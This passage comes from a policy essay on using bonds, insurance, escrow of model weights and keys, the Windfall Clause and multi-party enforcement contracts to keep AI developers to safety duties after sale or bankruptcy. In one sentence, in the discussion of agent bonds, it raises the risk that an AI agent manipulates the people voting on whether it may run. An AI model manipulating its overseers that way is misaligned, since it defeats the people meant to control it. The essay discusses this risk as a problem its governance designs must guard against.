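| Monitoring for misuse | The yearly cost of monitoring, times the years the model will stay in use | The owner withdraws the model and an auditor confirms it | An auditor finds that the owner switched the monitoring off |
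| Secure deletion | The cost of having specialists find and wipe every copy | An auditor certifies the deletion and no copy turns up for several years | A copy turns up |

Deletion needs the longest wait before a bond is released, because nobody can prove that no copy remains. Coal regulators have a similar difficulty with replanted land, so they require companies to show that the plants have survived for five years, or ten in dry areas.

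A bank or trust company could hold the money, with a public body as the beneficiary, as Vermont is for the site restoration money. An assessor chosen in advance should decide whether the owner has forfeited it, since the owner would always deny it and a surety firm would have a reason to side with the owner. The owner should also need outside consent to change the terms, just as NorthStar cannot amend its $140 million promise without permission from both Vermont's commission and the federal regulator.

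At a sale, the seller could be allowed to recover its deposit only after the buyer had deposited the same amount. Holding money back might also have helped in Character.AI's bankruptcy, where the buyer's contract did not require it to honour users' deletion requests. The bankruptcy court could have set aside part of the price until an auditor confirmed that the buyer had honoured them.

Money alone would not let a regulator take over every duty. Coal regulators can hire contractors to regrade an abandoned mine, but a contractor hired to monitor an AI model needs the owner's cooperation, or at least access to the systems the model runs on. The bond agreement would therefore have to provide that access if the owner defaulted.

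### How a bond deters

A bond can also serve as a penalty for a breach, and the amount needed for that may differ from the cost of the work. In the worked example at the start, deterring the buyer from stopping the safety tests took a penalty of $50 million, but the company had only $30 million to lose. If the buyer deposits $50 million of its own money and forfeits it on breach, it gains nothing by stopping the tests. With a slightly larger deposit, it would lose money.

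Whether a bond deters the company depends on where the deposit comes from. Suppose a surety firm guarantees the $50 million for a small fee and can recover only the company's $30 million afterwards. The bond compensates the public but doesn't add to the deterrent, because the company still has only $30 million to lose. A careful surety firm would ask the buyer for collateral, which would restore the deterrent. The Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement similarly observed that mining companies with surety bonds pay fees or have collateral tied up, which gives them a reason to finish the work that self-bonded companies lack.

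The owner must also replace a forfeited bond. Stopping the tests in the example saves $20 million every year, so a buyer that had already lost its deposit would have no reason to start testing again. The agreement could suspend the right to sell the model until the owner paid a new deposit. Wyoming's treatment of Alpha suggests that a regulator may hesitate to use this power against a large employer.

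### Losses that no insurer will cover

No realistic bond could pay for a catastrophe. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The company added that it might be unable to insure some AI liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all. Companies going public routinely list every danger they can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, so the warning is not a forecast. Still, Anthropic's cash would not cover a $1 trillion catastrophe. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the company held about $112.4 billion in cash at the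 end of June 2026, roughly a ninth of that amount.

Smaller AI losses are becoming harder to insure under ordinary policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies across 49 American states. This doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover, but it suggests that many insurers don't want to cover AI risks unintentionally. Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI, but these can have gaps too. Some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Even the developers of the most advanced models can't fully explain them. Cover may improve, as insurance against hacking went through a similar stage before a specialised market developed.

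The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks. The company was considering insuring itself with money from its investors. A mere promise to pay out of its general funds would be the AI version of a self-bond, and the money might be gone by the time a victim won in court. A separate fund that the company couldn't spend on anything else would be much safer.

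A bond can still help to prevent a catastrophe if the owner forfeits it for neglecting a precaution, before any harm occurs. The amount needed then depends on how much the owner saves by neglecting the precaution and how likely the owner is to be caught. In the example, $50 million is enough whether the skipped tests would have prevented $100 million of harm or $1 trillion. This is probably the best use of bonds in AI, but it protects the public only against dangers that a specific duty already covers.

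The original list can easily leave something out, as happens in mining. States cannot approve a coal mine that they expect to cause long-term water pollution, so the first bond doesn't include the cost of treating it. If pollution appears years later, the company may be unable to pay more. GAO found that coal companies had forfeited more than 450 financial assurances between 2007 and 2016. Outside bond pools, the money covered the required work in about 52 percent of cases and fell short in 22 percent, and regulators did not yet know whether it would be enough in the rest. Regulators have estimated the cost of mine cleanup for decades, so the first estimates for AI duties will probably be worse. Regular reviews would help if they happen while the company can still afford a larger bond.

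### Making cover compulsory

Weil, the law professor who proposed punitive damages for narrowly avoided catastrophes, would also require AI developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. But if a government required developers to carry more cover than insurers would sell, it would in effect ban their products. If it accepted policies with broad exclusions instead, the insurance would cover little.

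Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose that companies running AI agents post a bond against harm. People affected by an agent would contribute a special currency for or against letting it run, and a formula would favour many small contributions over one large one. Five supporters who give 4 each would count as *(5 × √4)² = 100*, while a single opponent who gives 36 would count as *(√36)² = 36*. The agent would receive computing power only if it had enough support and stayed within a separate safety limit. The company's liability would be capped while it operated within the approved limits.

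This would give potential victims a way to stop an agent before it hurt them, which a lawsuit rarely does. The liability cap is a more doubtful benefit, because anyone whose losses exceeded it would bear the rest. Chandra and colleagues accept that companies may not adopt the system unless a regulator makes them. They exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm because they consider a market inappropriate for it. Their model is theoretical, and they think the main unsolved problem is that an agent might manipulate the people voting on it.

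A bond pool could cover losses too large for one company's deposit. Coal companies in several states post smaller individual bonds and also pay into a common fund, generally through a charge on each ton they mine. AI developers could pay according to how much computing power their models use. However, pooling gives each company less reason to be careful, because its competitors will pay for part of any damage it causes. Each developer would still need a large enough deposit of its own to make carelessness expensive.

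Bonds also favour rich companies. A deposit of $50 million would hardly matter to Anthropic, but it would be six months' revenue for a start-up that earns $100 million a year. Exempting small developers would defeat the purpose, because liability deters companies with few assets the least. A fairer rule would base the deposit on what the model can do and let a small developer build it up over time. NorthStar put $30 million into its escrow account at the start and was to add the remaining $25 million by paying in a tenth of each later invoice. An AI developer could similarly pay in a share of its sales, as long as it had deposited enough before releasing its first dangerous model.

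## Escrow and the Windfall Clause: assets and profits pledged in advance

A forfeited bond gives a regulator money to hire engineers, but they can do little without the AI model, its test records and the software that monitors it. A developer can leave these in escrow with a neutral third party, who releases them only under agreed conditions. The Windfall Clause is a related proposal in which a developer promises the public part of any enormous profit before it knows whether it will earn one.

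### How software escrow works

Businesses have long used escrow to protect themselves against the failure of a software supplier. A customer often receives a program that runs but not its source code, which programmers need to repair it. As Clarke explains, the customer wants the code in certain circumstances and the supplier wants to keep it secret in all others. A typical arrangement has five steps:

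- The supplier, the customer and an escrow agent sign a contract that lists the events that allow a release.
- The supplier deposits the code and updates it as the product changes. Escode's *What is software escrow*, a vendor's guide, adds a list of every component that comes from someone else.
- The agent verifies the deposit. According to SCL's *Escrow Agreements*, the escrow firm NCC offers a basic integrity test or full verification. In the fullest tests, the agent tries to build a working program from the deposit.
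- If a release event occurs, such as the supplier's insolvency, the customer asks for the material. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow*, also from a vendor, describes a period in which the supplier can dispute the request.
- The customer uses the material under a licence. The contract has to grant this too, because possessing a copy of the code doesn't give anyone the right to change it.

The sale of a supplier can also be a release event. Mondaq's *Software escrows as part of an intellectual property strategy* warns that a competitor of the customer may buy the supplier and then alter the product, discontinue it or stop supporting it. Public authorities can also have an interest in old software. Clarke notes that since the early 1980s, French tax law has required businesses to keep their accounting software for six years.

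### When the developer goes bankrupt

A bankrupt company can "reject", or stop performing, a contract that both sides still have to perform. Riback recounts in *A Hole in § 365(n)* that an American appeals court held in the 1985 *Lubrizol* case that rejecting a technology licence also ended the licensee's right to use the technology. The U.S. Congress responded in 1988 by adding section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code. The Senate Judiciary Committee wanted to make clear that a bankrupt company cannot cut off a licensee's rights on its own.

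The licensee can now either treat the licence as terminated or keep its rights under the licence and "any agreement supplementary to" it, according to the text in Cooley's *Section 365(n)* (2008). The sample contract terms in *Drafting Exercises* therefore have the supplier acknowledge that the escrow agreement is supplementary to the licence. A licensee that keeps its rights must go on paying royalties, and Skadden (2010) points out that it cannot deduct from them any money the bankrupt company owes it. If Character.AI went bankrupt, Google could probably use section 365(n) to keep its licence to the company's models.

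Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code protects a customer's use of a model much better than it protects safety. The licensee can enforce exclusivity but cannot force the bankrupt developer to keep its other promises, so a promise to monitor for misuse or repair safeguards loses most of its value. The licensee also has no right to anything the developer creates after the bankruptcy filing, according to FindLaw's *Bankruptcy Code Section 365(n) Protects Licensees Right to Continued Use*. It may keep a model with a known flaw and have no claim to the later fix.

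Many AI customers may not have even the protection of section 365(n). Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* concludes that a licence to secret model weights (a model's trained parameters) probably qualifies. A contract for access through the developer's servers, which is how most customers use closed models, may not. Where section 365(n) applies, the licensee's rights generally survive a sale of the bankrupt business.

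### Deposits that don't work

A deposit is useless if nobody can build the product from it. EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* explains that suppliers often include other companies' software in their products and may have no right to deposit it. EscrowTech sells escrow services, so it has a reason to emphasise such risks, but this problem follows from how companies write software. Many AI products have the same problem because they run on a model that belongs to somebody else.

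In *Source Code Escrow*, Mezrich (2001), writing from outside the industry, questions whether customers need escrow at all, partly because releases are infrequent. He also finds weaknesses in agents' confidentiality and their limited liability. Escrow can still be worthwhile if releases are rare, just as fire insurance can be if claims are rare, but most deposits never face a real test. It is hard to know how many would fail one, because the contracts are private and the firms that inspect deposits also sell the inspections.

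AI deposits go out of date especially fast. If a developer deposits a model in January, repairs its safeguards in March and fails in June, the recipient gets the version without the repair. Codekeeper advertises daily updates and tests that rebuild and run the whole AI system. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but a contract could sensibly require both features.

### What an AI developer could deposit

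Ordinary escrow keeps a product running for the customer, but a safety duty may require someone to restrict the product or switch it off. Releasing a dangerous model to every customer of a failed developer would increase the danger. A safety escrow should therefore usually name a regulator or a safety organisation as the recipient, and what should be deposited depends on the duty.

| Deposit | Duty it could protect after a sale or insolvency | What else the recipient needs |
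|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Retesting the model after an incident | Computing power, engineers, and the code that runs the model |
| Safety documentation | Warning the new owner and regulators about known dangers | Experts who can interpret it, and later test results |
| Monitoring tools | Detecting misuse | Access to the model's live traffic, and staff who can act on an alert |
| Keys that unlock the weights | Withholding the model until a buyer accepts the safety duties | Certainty that no unlocked copy exists elsewhere |

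Documentation is the best thing to deposit first because it is cheap to store and useful to a buyer whose staff never tested the model. It needs protection, since a list of the model's weaknesses would also help an attacker. Monitoring tools are worth depositing only if the contract also gives the recipient access to the servers.

Holding the decryption keys in escrow offers the most control, but only for a short time. If the developer encrypts the weights and an escrow agent holds the key, a buyer can't run the model until the agent is satisfied that the buyer has agreed in writing to the safety duties. Once the buyer has unlocked the weights, it can copy them and no longer needs the agent.

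Baker Donelson reports that escrow for source code or model weights is "gaining traction" as suppliers fail, but names no developer or regulator that uses it. Codekeeper's *AI Escrow* lists weights, training data and deployment settings among the materials the company will store. AI escrow is therefore commercially available, mainly to protect customers' businesses, but its availability is not evidence that any leading developer has deposited its most capable model or that a regulator has required one to.

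### Another copy to steal

The main danger of depositing weights is theft. A thief who copies them can use the model as freely as if the developer had released it. Every escrow agent is another target, probably with less money for security than the developer. The agent also has limited liability and could never pay for a catastrophe that followed a leak.

Splitting the decryption key among several holders reduces the risk of theft. Suppose one agent stores the encrypted weights and five others each hold a part of the key, with any three parts enough to unlock the weights. If each keyholder independently has a 5 percent chance of having its part stolen, the chance that thieves obtain at least three parts is about 0.12 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single keyholder with the whole key. The true figure would be higher if the five used the same security software or employed people whom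 the same criminals could bribe. Thieves could also still target the developer's own copy. Unless a duty requires someone else to run the model, it is safer not to deposit the weights.

### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed that AI developers sign a binding promise to give away part of any historically unprecedented profit. They worked at Oxford University and had some funding from OpenAI. They wanted the money to help people who lose their jobs to AI and to spread the gains across countries, so the promise is not itself a safety duty. But a developer that must share its profits may have less reason to neglect safety to earn them. As with a safety promise, the developer will most want to break this one when keeping it becomes expensive.

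The amount owed rises with the company's yearly profit, as income tax rises with income. Profit is measured as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | Nothing |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 1 to 10 percent | 20 percent |
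| Above 10 percent | 50 percent |

Suppose a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion. In billions of dollars, this comes to

*0 + 24.12 + 464 = 488.12*,

or just under 10 percent of its profit.

A pledge of windfall profits looks cheap to a company that will probably never earn them. In a conference paper, *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) assumed a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 and discounted future payments by 10 percent a year. They put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million. A direct calculation from their assumptions gives about $1 billion, but a large technology company could afford either amount.

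Signing early also makes the pledge easier to defend in court. Directors must act in the company's interest, and American courts judge their decisions by what they could have known at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a promise with a low expected cost and some benefit to the company's reputation would pass this test, and that shareholders would have about three years from signing to challenge it. Waiting weakens this defense. Investors now value Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars, so its directors would find it harder to call the expected cost trivial than they would have when the company was worth less.

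*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, 2021) found in a formal model that companies sign the clause more often when the competition between them is more dangerous, and that they rarely want to withdraw after learning one another's capabilities. In practice, though, OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' profits in its 2025 restructuring, years before it expected to make a profit. O'Keefe and colleagues had cited that cap as a precedent for the clause.

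### Would a court make the company pay?

The company would owe the money to a "distributor", an organisation that spends it for the public. O'Keefe and colleagues expect American courts to treat the promise as an ordinary contract if the distributor takes on duties in return, such as setting up charitable programmes. The small payments in the 1 percent bracket would also help, because a company that has made them for years can hardly claim that it never intended a binding promise.

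*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student who shelved the project in 2023, argues that English courts are unlikely to order an adequate remedy. If the company broke the agreement before the windfall arrived, a judge might consider the lost donations too speculative to compensate. Breaking the agreement could then cost the company less than keeping it. If the company in the example saw a 30 percent chance of having to pay in full, its expected cost would be $146 billion a year (0.3 × $488.12 billion) plus legal fees.

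The student suggests letting a panel of experts set the damages, but recognises that the developer would push for experts who are sceptical about AI. Another suggestion is a term in which both sides agree that a windfall is a realistic possibility, but the student thinks a court would probably strike this out as a penalty. Pledging shares instead of cash is more promising, because English courts regard some shares as unique and are more willing to order a company to hand them over. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, but accept that a company this rich might still find loopholes or corrupt the people meant to enforce the promise.

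### Moving the profits elsewhere

A company could try to avoid paying under the clause by earning its windfall through a subsidiary, so O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of the whole corporate group. Paying the money to shareholders first would normally be illegal, because a company can pay dividends only from what remains after its debts. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an analysis of English law, does not treat dividends as a serious problem either.

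Selling the technology to a company that never signed the clause is a more serious problem. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price counts as profit, so a seller that accepts a fair price gains nothing by avoiding the clause. That works if everyone already expects the windfall, but not if the sale comes earlier, while success is uncertain and the price is lower.

Suppose the company in the example sells an unfinished system for $1 trillion, all of it profit. It owes a one-time payment of $7.32 billion, which is 1 percent of the $732 billion above the first threshold. If the system then earns the buyer $5 trillion a year, the buyer owes nothing, whereas the original company would have owed $488 billion every year. A court might refuse to undo the sale if the buyer acted in good faith.

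After a takeover, the signatory still owes the money, but its new parent company never signed and can have another subsidiary build the next model outside the agreement. To prevent this, the original agreement would need to forbid any change of control until the buyer had signed for its whole group.

### Naming several people who can sue

Such a term still needs someone who will enforce it. The legal scholar Geoffrey Manne proposed that charities give outsiders a contractual right to monitor and sue their managers. O'Keefe and colleagues, who call these outsiders "contract plaintiffs", borrow the idea for one possible version of the distributor. An AI developer could also appoint contract plaintiffs to enforce its safety duties.

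*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) gives a more detailed design for promises to reward AI systems for being safe and useful. It builds on a discussion with Gabriel Weil, the law professor who proposed larger punitive damages. An AI system can't sue, so the developer signs separate contracts with several people the system trusts. Each person publicly recommends that AI systems cooperate, and the developer owes each person the reward if the systems do so and would spend it acceptably. These people promise to spend the money as the systems ask, though no court would enforce that promise.

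The future victims of an AI accident have a similar problem, because nobody can name them in a contract today. A developer could instead promise the same safety duty by contract to, say, a university, an insurer, a consumer group and two retired regulators, and give each the right to stop a breach in court. In the worked example at the start, a breach was worth $20 million to the buyer and cost the enforcer $5 million, so the buyer could afford to buy a waiver. If five such enforcers each wanted at least $5 million, the waivers would cost at least $25 million, which is more than the breach is worth to the buyer.

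Any one of the five enforcers could also veto changes to a rule that no longer makes sense. Letting any four of the five approve a change would make amendments easier, but it would lower the minimum price of a waiver to $20 million, equal to the profit from the breach. The number of enforcers therefore has to grow with that profit.

One commenter on Nardo's proposal asked what would prevent a developer from bankrupting the trusted people it had signed with or quietly settling with them. The contracts could require the developer to publish every settlement and pay the trusted people's legal costs. Another commenter suggested leaving the money with an escrow agent so that the trusted people would not be tempted to keep it. Nardo thinks the scheme's credibility comes mostly from the character of the people chosen, which is also a reason to choose several.

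Damages are a weaker remedy for broken safety duties than for Nardo's rewards. Someone who never receives a promised payment has lost a definite sum, but a university loses little when a developer skips a test, so a court might award it almost nothing. The contract should therefore let the enforcers ask a court to order the developer to carry out the test. It could also add a fixed payment, small enough not to look like a penalty.

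These contracts would not automatically bind someone who buys the model. The developer would have to promise each enforcer that it will sell only to a buyer who signs the same terms, and publish that promise so that no buyer can plausibly claim ignorance. Key escrow would make the promise harder to break. If an agent held the only key to the encrypted weights and could release it only with the enforcers' agreement, a buyer who refused to sign could not decrypt the model.
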